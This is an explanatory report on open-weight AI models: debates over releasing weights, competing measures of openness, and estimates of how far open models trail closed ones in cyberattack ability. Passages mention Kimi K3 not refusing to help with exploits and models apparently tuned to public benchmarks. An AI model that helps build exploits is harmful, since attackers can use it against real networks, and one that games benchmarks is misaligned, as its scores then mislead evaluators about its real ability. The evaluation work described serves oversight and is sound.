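Open models help defenders more against cyberattacks than against biological ones. Defenders can use an open model to find holes in ordinary software and then patch them, but there is no comparably quick way to protect people against a new virus. Society needs other defences, such as the checks on DNA orders that Tse and colleagues mention, and these take time to build.

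### The questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

| Question | Answer that favours release | Answer that favours holding back |
|---|---|---|
| How far do open models trail closed ones? | Far enough for defenders to see new dangers in closed models first and prepare | So little that dangerous abilities become public before defences are ready |
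| Do safeguards survive release? | Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and restoring it is expensive | Attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards or restore the knowledge |
| Who gains more from release? | Defenders, because they use the models widely and can act on what they find | Attackers, because they need only one success and defences take years |
| Can restriction work? | No, because someone else will publish a similar model | Yes, because few developers can train such a model and governments can influence them |

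In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyberattack abilities, according to Hedlin. A shorter lag does more to limit the power of the leading closed companies, because everyone else soon has something nearly as good, but it gives defenders less time to prepare.

Durable safeguards would do the most to bring the two sides together. The case against always releasing models depends on the premise that a model becomes more dangerous to publish as its general capability grows. This need not be true if developers can permanently remove dangerous abilities. The concern about loss of control would remain, because it does not depend on a human attacker.

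If restriction cannot work, a developer that holds back loses the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Sacks similarly argues that regulation requiring developers to wait for tests and approval would handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints. The Chinese company Z.ai provides some evidence against this assumption about China. It let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, citing the model's potential for harmful use.

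Some disagreement would remain even if these questions were fully answered. Someone who considers a small chance of a catastrophic attack intolerable may oppose a release that someone more worried about corporate power supports.

### A threshold that both sides accept

Many people on both sides accept that some models are safe enough to publish and that others could be too dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject a simple choice between open and closed for this reason. Amodei's support for harmless open models implies a threshold. The guide that Z.ai's staff helped to write recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines", including some for biological and cyber abilities. The July letter opposed "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones.

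Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for an open model than for a closed one. The provider of a closed model can test it with the filters and monitoring it will have in use, but a developer planning to publish weights has to test the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from them. The threshold can also rise as society's defences improve, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish later.

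A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one, which favours delay when the evidence is unclear. During the delay, though, researchers and defenders go without the model, and the companies that already have it extend their lead. If nobody ever considers the evidence good enough, the model stays closed permanently, which is what people worried about concentrated power fear.

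The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Amodei wants developers to test their models before release. The US government's 2024 decision put the burden on those who wanted restrictions. Both approaches can fail if evaluators compare each new model only with the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, so a series of releases could cross the threshold even if each one looked acceptable.

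## How openness itself is evaluated

Several governments now give open models benefits that closed ones do not get, so officials have to decide which models count as open. The White House's review of advanced models exempts American open ones, China's draft export rules would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, and the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements. Subsidies, purchasing preferences and academic credit for open work also require deciding what counts as open.

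Suppose a science ministry pays developers to release open models so that universities can study how models learn from data. If publishing the weights is enough to qualify, a company can take the money for a release it had already planned and withhold the data the universities need. A stricter rule that excluded every model with unpublished data could also go wrong. A justice ministry that only wants to fine-tune a model in its own building would gain little from it, because the ministry needs only the weights and a permissive licence.

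The reward for openness also gives developers a reason to use the term "open source" too loosely. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) call this "open-washing" in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. They argue that a practical way to assess openness is urgently needed because the AI Act gives open-source systems special treatment.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone is free to:

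- use it for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it with others, modified or not, for any purpose

With ordinary software, a programmer who has the source code under an open licence can do all of this. A model has no single equivalent of source code, so the definition requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the initiative calls "data information". Data information is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

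The developer has to describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must list the public data and any data that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to find them. It does not have to publish the data. The definition requires the same data information and code from a company that calls only its weights open source.

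Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) describes the definition's approach as "take it or leave it", because a developer must open every component except the training data. That exception caused most of the dispute. If a model were trained on web pages, a publisher's newspaper archive and a hospital's patient notes, its developer could meet the definition by listing the pages, naming the publisher and describing the notes. Someone who wanted to rebuild the model could download the pages that still existed and pay for the archive, but could not get the notes.

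Barker (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, argues that the definition cannot achieve its goals without the complete training data, and that it could reduce respect for the older software definition. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the initiative's forum, proposes as a compromise that, if the data must be left out, the name should reflect this, for example "Open Source AI Lite".

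The initiative's reply is partly legal. Open Source Initiative's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* gives the example of web text whose owner has reserved all rights but has not opted out of AI training. A developer may lawfully train on it but may not republish it. Even public-domain material poses a problem, because countries define the public domain differently. An article from All Things Open adds that requiring developers to publish their training data would confine open-source AI to smaller datasets and rule out models built on private data such as medical records.

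According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who examined existing systems while the initiative was drafting the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for changing a model.

The legal argument is a good reason not to demand that every developer publish everything, but it does not show that a description of the data gives people the same freedom to study a model as the data would. A researcher who suspects that a model saw the answers to a test during training needs the actual text, which a description may not let them recover because web pages change. The qualified label would have addressed this problem with little harm to developers who could not publish their data, since they would still have had a recognised category.

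Few developers have tried to meet even the weaker rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data information the definition requires. OpenUK, a British industry body, concluded in July 2026 that the definition "did not gain support" and that measuring a model's components separately was probably a better approach. OpenUK had helped Meta launch Llama 2 and is hardly neutral about strict definitions, but Mozilla's count also suggests that developers have not adopted this one. A state that reserved its benefits for models meeting the definition would have a clear rule, but almost no prominent models would qualify.

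### Measuring the components

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which requires everything in the class below it. It separates completeness, meaning how many of the components a developer has released, from openness, meaning whether each component's licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The last column of this table follows *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation by a co-author of the framework.

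| Class | Components it adds | What users can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card, sample outputs (optional) | Run and fine-tune the model, and sell products built on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Training and testing code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools | Follow the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims |
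| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data-processing code, weights from intermediate stages of training, further metadata (optional) | Audit the whole process and train a similar model |

A model card is a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results, and a data card summarises a dataset. Even the lowest class requires a data card, so a developer that discloses nothing about its data cannot qualify for any class. A developer that published its weights, its code and a full description of its data without releasing the datasets could satisfy the Open Source Initiative, but would reach Class II at most.

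Under the framework, a release does not qualify for a class if any required component has a restrictive licence. White and colleagues make an exception for the datasets in Class I, which may have any licence or none. They do not consider BLOOM open because its licence is restrictive. They also found that many developers had not thought about licensing, and that nearly 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

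Academics at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which judges each model on 14 points. Five concern the availability of the training code and of the training data and weights for both the base model and the version people use. Six concern documentation, from notes on the code and hardware to a peer-reviewed paper. The last three are a packaged release, an API and the licences.

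The licence is only one of fourteen points in the European Open Source AI Index, so some verdicts differ from those based on the licence alone. In the August 2026 list, YuLan, from a Chinese university's AI school, is first, followed by Switzerland's Apertus, BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM) and OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2. None of the four comes from a company that sells access to models. DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen are much further down. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who assessed R1 for the index, suggest that DeepSeek's main advantage may be its carefully selected training data. If so, withholding the data lets the company describe its methods freely without helping competitors match its models.

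Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies rather than models, using 100 indicators that also cover what happens after release, such as how people use the product. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 74% the year before.

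The five developers of open-weight models in the index scored higher on average than the eight closed developers in every part of the test. But publishing weights did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, while Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records that Meta fell from 60 to 31. IBM, which also publishes open models, led with 95. Because the open group has only five companies, IBM's score probably accounts for much of the difference between the averages.

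### Two releases, scored

Leading open-weight releases typically include the model's weights, under a licence such as MIT, and a paper that explains the training in general terms, but no training code or information about the data. Apertus is at the most open end of the range, with its weights, code and data all public.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has an openness index that makes the comparison easy to work through. It gives up to three points for each of six things and converts the total to a score out of 100:

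| What earns the points | The laboratory | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for the weights | 3 | 3 |
| Access to the training data | 0 | 3 |
| Licence for the data | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation of methods | 2 | 3 |
| Training code and its licence | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Score out of 100 | 44 | 89 |

Apertus loses only two points, both because people who reuse the data must credit the source. In December 2026 it was tied with OLMo 3 for first place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 83, so a large company can come close when, like Nvidia, it makes its money from something other than selling models.

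Apertus would probably reach Class I under the Model Openness Framework. The European Open Source AI Index found that its training data, code and intermediate weights were public when the model was released in September 2025. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave Apertus's public summary of training data 92.9% for transparency, the highest score of any summary it had assessed. The laboratory's release, by contrast, would fail even Class III because it has no data card. It would also fail the Open Source AI Definition because it lacks data information and training code.

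The measures therefore give the same result for Apertus but different results for the laboratory's model. An official who set a pass mark of 40 on the Artificial Analysis scale would treat that model as open, but one who required Class III would not. The most widely used open models meet the first standard but not the second, so the choice of measure could decide who gets a subsidy.

A small change to the licence would widen the gap. If the laboratory added Moonshot's rule for Kimi K2, which requires the most successful products to display the model's name, Artificial Analysis would take off two points, lowering the score to 33. White and colleagues exclude modified open licences that add restrictions, so the same rule would probably keep the model out of every class, even if the laboratory then published all its data.

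People can also reach different results with the same framework. Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*, a newsletter article, reports that the framework's online tool puts DeepSeek-R1 in Class III. But Blankvoort and Dingemanse found no datasheet for R1, and the framework requires a data card, which serves much the same purpose. Either the tool accepted another document in place of the data card, or its requirements are looser than the written rules.

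### Chinese platforms, certificates and credits

China's best-known evaluation platforms measure what models can do, and they rank closed models alongside open ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government backs, runs OpenCompass. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the Beijing city government supported from its start, runs FlagEval. Both platforms test knowledge, reasoning and programming, among other things, and publish the results. A high rank on either doesn't show whether the developer has released its data or code.

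Both institutes also build their own models. The European Open Source AI Index lists Intern-S1 from Shanghai and AquilaChat from Beijing, and ranks neither near the top for openness. The institutes' role as both developers and evaluators could matter under China's draft export rule, which covers the world's ten most capable models but doesn't specify a leaderboard. If the ministries chose a domestic one, an institute that develops models would help decide which of its competitors needed a licence.

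The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs "Trusted Open Source" assessments, which resemble certification. They look mainly at how companies and projects manage open-source code, such as whether they comply with licences and deal with security flaws. The results are useful to a bank choosing a supplier, but they don't measure how open a model is, because a company can manage its code well and still keep its training data secret.

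The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions call for rewards for open-source contributors and a way to evaluate their work. The opinions encourage universities to count this work towards students' credits and recognise it among staff achievements. Because they only encourage this, the effect depends on each university's rules for degrees and promotion.

Since 2020, the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run a summer programme that pays students for work on open-source projects once a mentor accepts it. A system that awarded degree credit instead of money would need a similar check. Researchers at East China Normal University have developed a statistical alternative to mentor review called OpenRank, which treats developers and projects as a network and estimates each contributor's influence from their activity in it.

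A university that gave students credit for the number of contributions they made would get more contributions, but not necessarily better software. OpenUK reports that AI-written contributions already overwhelm open-source projects, and a student with a coding agent could produce dozens in an afternoon. OpenUK also notes that companies usually build models themselves and share them as finished products, so most of the credit would go to work on tools. A student can improve a program that runs Qwen far more easily than contribute to Qwen's training.

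### What a good score leaves out

A developer can call its product open source without passing any of these tests. In 2025 the privacy company Proton described the code of its AI assistant, Lumo, as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) points out that Proton also said it had built Lumo on open-source models but did not name them. Lumo ranks last in the European index, but Proton's customers would need to know about the index to find this out.

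Formal assessments can be generous too, especially about data. Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that the European index accepts any one of four disclosures as satisfactory: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books needs the list of sources, while an engineer trying to repeat the training needs the filtering method. Either could choose a model with a good mark for data and find that the developer had withheld the part they needed.

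Some developers disclose only part of the relevant information, which makes a yes-or-no answer misleading. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek explained how it acquired data for its V3 model, but did not specify which data it collected from the web itself and which came from existing datasets. The company also did not fully describe the additional data it used to turn V3 into R1.

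None of these methods measures how dangerous a model is. On the Artificial Analysis scale, a model that can break into a company's network gets the same three points for downloadable weights as one that can only translate. Government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI test for dangerous abilities separately.

A developer can even lose marks for being careful. White and colleagues recommend that a Class I release include the training data from both before and after processing. If a developer had filtered out papers on dangerous viruses to keep its model from learning from them, following this advice would mean publishing those papers. The framework does let developers limit what they share if the data are sensitive, provided they document the limits. Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise accepts that safety can be a reason to withhold information, and does not treat any score as ideal. A government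 that paid more for a higher score would be treating the highest score as ideal, and would need a separate safety test to avoid paying developers to publish material they had good reason to withhold.

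## How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually judge how capable open models are by how long they lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model could break into a certain kind of network in February and no open model could until June, the lag was four months.

Security officials see the lag as time to prepare. A bank that can use the best closed model in February has until June to find and repair the weaknesses the model exposes, before anyone can download an open model with the same ability and no safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives this as the reason the lag matters and calls the window short. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that limiting access to closed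 models can still keep their hacking abilities from attackers. In June, Washington barred foreigners from two closed models. An order like that can keep an ability from them for about as long as the lag.

People often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. CAISI compares the two countries, while UK AISI compares open models with closed ones. Their results would diverge if an American company released an open model near the frontier, or if a Chinese company kept its best model to itself. In May 2026 Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later.

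### How CAISI turns test answers into months

Raw percentages are a poor way to compare models, because a model that solves 80% of an easy test may be weaker than one that solves 40% of a hard test. CAISI therefore uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from all the students' answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

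Each model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each task gets one number for its difficulty, δ. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model's chance of solving the task as a standard S-shaped function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. In general, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI scales ability scores so that a 200-point lead triples the odds.

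A gap of 400 points therefore multiplies the odds of solving a task by nine. If the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger model solves it 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). If the weaker model solves a task one time in ten, the stronger model solves it half the time. In its later reports, CAISI describes 400 points as ten times the odds, which is nearly the same scale.

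CAISI measures how far a Chinese model lags by plotting each model's ability against its release date and finding when American models reached the same level. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, released the same week as V4 Pro, got 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

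These scores imply that the American frontier rose by roughly 50 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, CAISI's statistical margin for V4 Pro, 28 points in either direction, changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks. The choice of tasks can change it by much more.

### UK AISI's tasks and simulated networks

UK AISI has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and it uses two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a set of short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. For its July 2026 comparison, the institute used 70 tasks whose results it could compare with older ones. A technically trained person with little security knowledge could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had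 five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The company network that Kimi K3 attacked is one of these, called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The model starts inside the undefended network, can use up to 100 million tokens, and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

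A model can do well on the short tasks and still get stuck in the network, because it loses track of a long plan or cannot complete one particular step. UK AISI cannot always tell which happened. It also has fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats network results as weaker evidence.

### Chinese models from DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI's first comparison, published in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every performance test. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI did not announce a lag in months.

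CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) and slightly beat it on one set of mathematics problems. It did much worse on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where it solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 49.5%, so part of the gap was between Chinese and American developers rather than between open and closed models.

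The same pattern appeared in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first of these models for which CAISI estimated a lag:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
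| Rewriting tools in another programming language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

All three models scored close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it barely distinguished them. V4 Pro fell well behind on the puzzles, the private programming test and the hacking exercises. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

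Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall it performed like GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it trailed by about six months. In cyber abilities it performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months. In earlier Chinese models, by contrast, cyber tasks were among the weakest areas.

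UK AISI's separate tests gave a similar result in July. At all four difficulty levels of the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute combined these results to estimate a gap of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The newer estimate is based on two open models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

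### Kimi K3 and the hardest cyber tests

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) covers ExploitBench as well as the simulated network. Carnegie Mellon University developed this test from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to a full exploit, which lets it run any code on the target.

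| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 but produced no full exploits. It succeeded in one of ten network attacks, while the two strongest American models succeeded in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* interprets this as a sign that K3 has the ability but cannot use it reliably.

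The two institutes rightly called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so K3's place on CAISI's cyber scale is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so they were comparing K3 with versions the public cannot use. K3 did not refuse to help with exploits, so the practical gap for a criminal choosing between K3 and an ordinary subscription to an American model was smaller than the table suggests.

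The gap in the table is also much larger than the gap in general tests published at about the same time. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After K3's announcement, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the general lag at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed estimate of six to nine.

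### Estimates from autumn 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared it with American AI in its headline. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave a more exact figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber abilities, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A model six months behind can still be dangerous if the closed models of six months ago were already good at hacking.

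Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in general ability are lower. The group's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, puts the average lag at three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a lag of four months by May 2026, or 8 points on Epoch's general index. It compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a September test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, open models were about seven months behind.

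*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December, scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, so the leading Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the leading American one.

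K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open model. The lag is therefore smallest on the day an open model is released. Release-day lags show little sign of a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

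### Why the same model can be two months behind or eight

Several evaluators compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, so it is a convenient test of estimates of how far open models trail. One estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on Artificial Analysis' scores.

| Who made the comparison | What they used | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
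| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose itself | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated company network | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

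Much of this spread comes from whether developers could have seen the test. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train models on similar questions to raise the score. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, measured the effect with about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

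The post also suggests one reason private tests might exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators use an open model through another host instead of the Chinese developer's own service, and that host may run the model badly without anyone noticing. CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the weights and running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controls. Its V4 Pro result still falls within the post's range for private tests, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

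The number of tokens a model may use matters too, because a model with a larger allowance can try more approaches and correct more mistakes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on how long a hacking task AI can complete, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it retry its failures with 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The length of task that leading models can manage was doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger allowance was equivalent to about ten months of progress. A test that gave one model a much larger allowance than another would therefore not compare them fairly. CAISI and UK AISI set equal limits, and UK AISI found the same closed models comparable when it raised its limit to 50 million tokens per task.

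Under equal token limits, a full run through UK AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so about 71 runs of V4 Pro cost as much as one of Opus. Extra runs only help with tasks that a model can sometimes do. K3's record in the network suggests a one in ten chance of success per attempt, which would give it a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But K3 may be unable to produce a full exploit in Chrome, however many attempts it gets.

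Evaluators can also measure the lag only from the date they learn of a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The lag behind what exists inside Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore longer than any published figure. The public date is more useful to a bank's security team, which could not have used the private model to prepare.

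Defenders want to know when open models will match today's closed ones, but even an accurate measurement of the lag shows only how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones. UK AISI warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict when open models will catch up, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Such jumps do not immediately lengthen the measured lag, which counts only levels that an open model has already matched.

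When progress is fast, even a short lag can mean a sizeable difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI models can complete. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

Sources disagree about whether the lag is growing. The forum post found that it was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. The online chart, which uses one general index, shows the lag peaking at almost ten months in December 2024 and then falling to between two and three and a half months. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed too. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the period since 2022 into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered at the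 time, because a fixed set of tests eventually becomes too easy to separate the best models. The current lag is better established than the trend. Late 2026 estimates of about three months on a general index and six to seven months on cyber are compatible. A government preparing for attacks should plan around the cyber figure, while allowing for a sudden release that shortens it.

### CAISI's interest in the result

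CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, and the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to order CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. When CAISI published the first one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI therefore has a reason to find a long lag, and its figure of eight months for V4 Pro is the longest in the table above. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60, which doesn't suggest a lag of eight months.

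One objection to the method is that using a single number for ability relies on the assumption that a model which is better at one kind of task is better at the others. V4 Pro's near-perfect mathematics scores and poor hacking scores fit that assumption badly. Another objection is that CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as all three mathematics tests put together. V4 Pro did poorly on the puzzles, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 did not include them. Some of the apparent improvement from eight months behind to six may therefore come from the change of tests.

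Outsiders cannot check the private tests. CAISI has not published PortBench, its own test, on which both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did badly. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but readers in Beijing or Brussels must then trust an American agency. Even in public tests, small differences in scores depend on the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint report two weeks later.

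CAISI took several precautions against biasing the result. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's scores, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and checked its installation by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used Z.ai's own prompt, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A commenter on the forum post noticed that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. CAISI had averaged the results differently, which made these two American models look worse.

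Other evaluators' agreement with CAISI is stronger evidence than any of these precautions. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, found the same four-month cyber lag for GLM-5.2 on its short tasks. The forum post's private benchmarks, none of them from CAISI, showed a lag at least as long as CAISI's. Political interest shows more in how Lutnick presented the results than in the measurements. But CAISI's eight-month figure is an estimate for one model on one demanding set of tests, so quoting it as the general gap between China and the United States would be a mistake.

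### Whether distillation explains the pattern

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of improving K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but almost no exploits. A model trained on them would do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

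The timing limits how much of K3 could have come from Fable. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but hardly long enough for the main training of such a large model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, though that would be a different accusation.

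Other Chinese models fit the explanation less well. V4 Pro was weak on abstract puzzles and on rewriting software tools, tasks that safety filters don't block. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber abilities than overall, whereas filtered answers should have left it further behind in cyber.

Training to the test explains more of these cases. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees signs that K3 was tuned to well-known benchmarks in a way that weakened its more general ability (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Clark's employer competes with Moonshot, but the difference between scores on public and private benchmarks supports the same suspicion about open models in general. Distillation could also contribute, if a model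 learns to imitate good answers without learning the skill that produced them.

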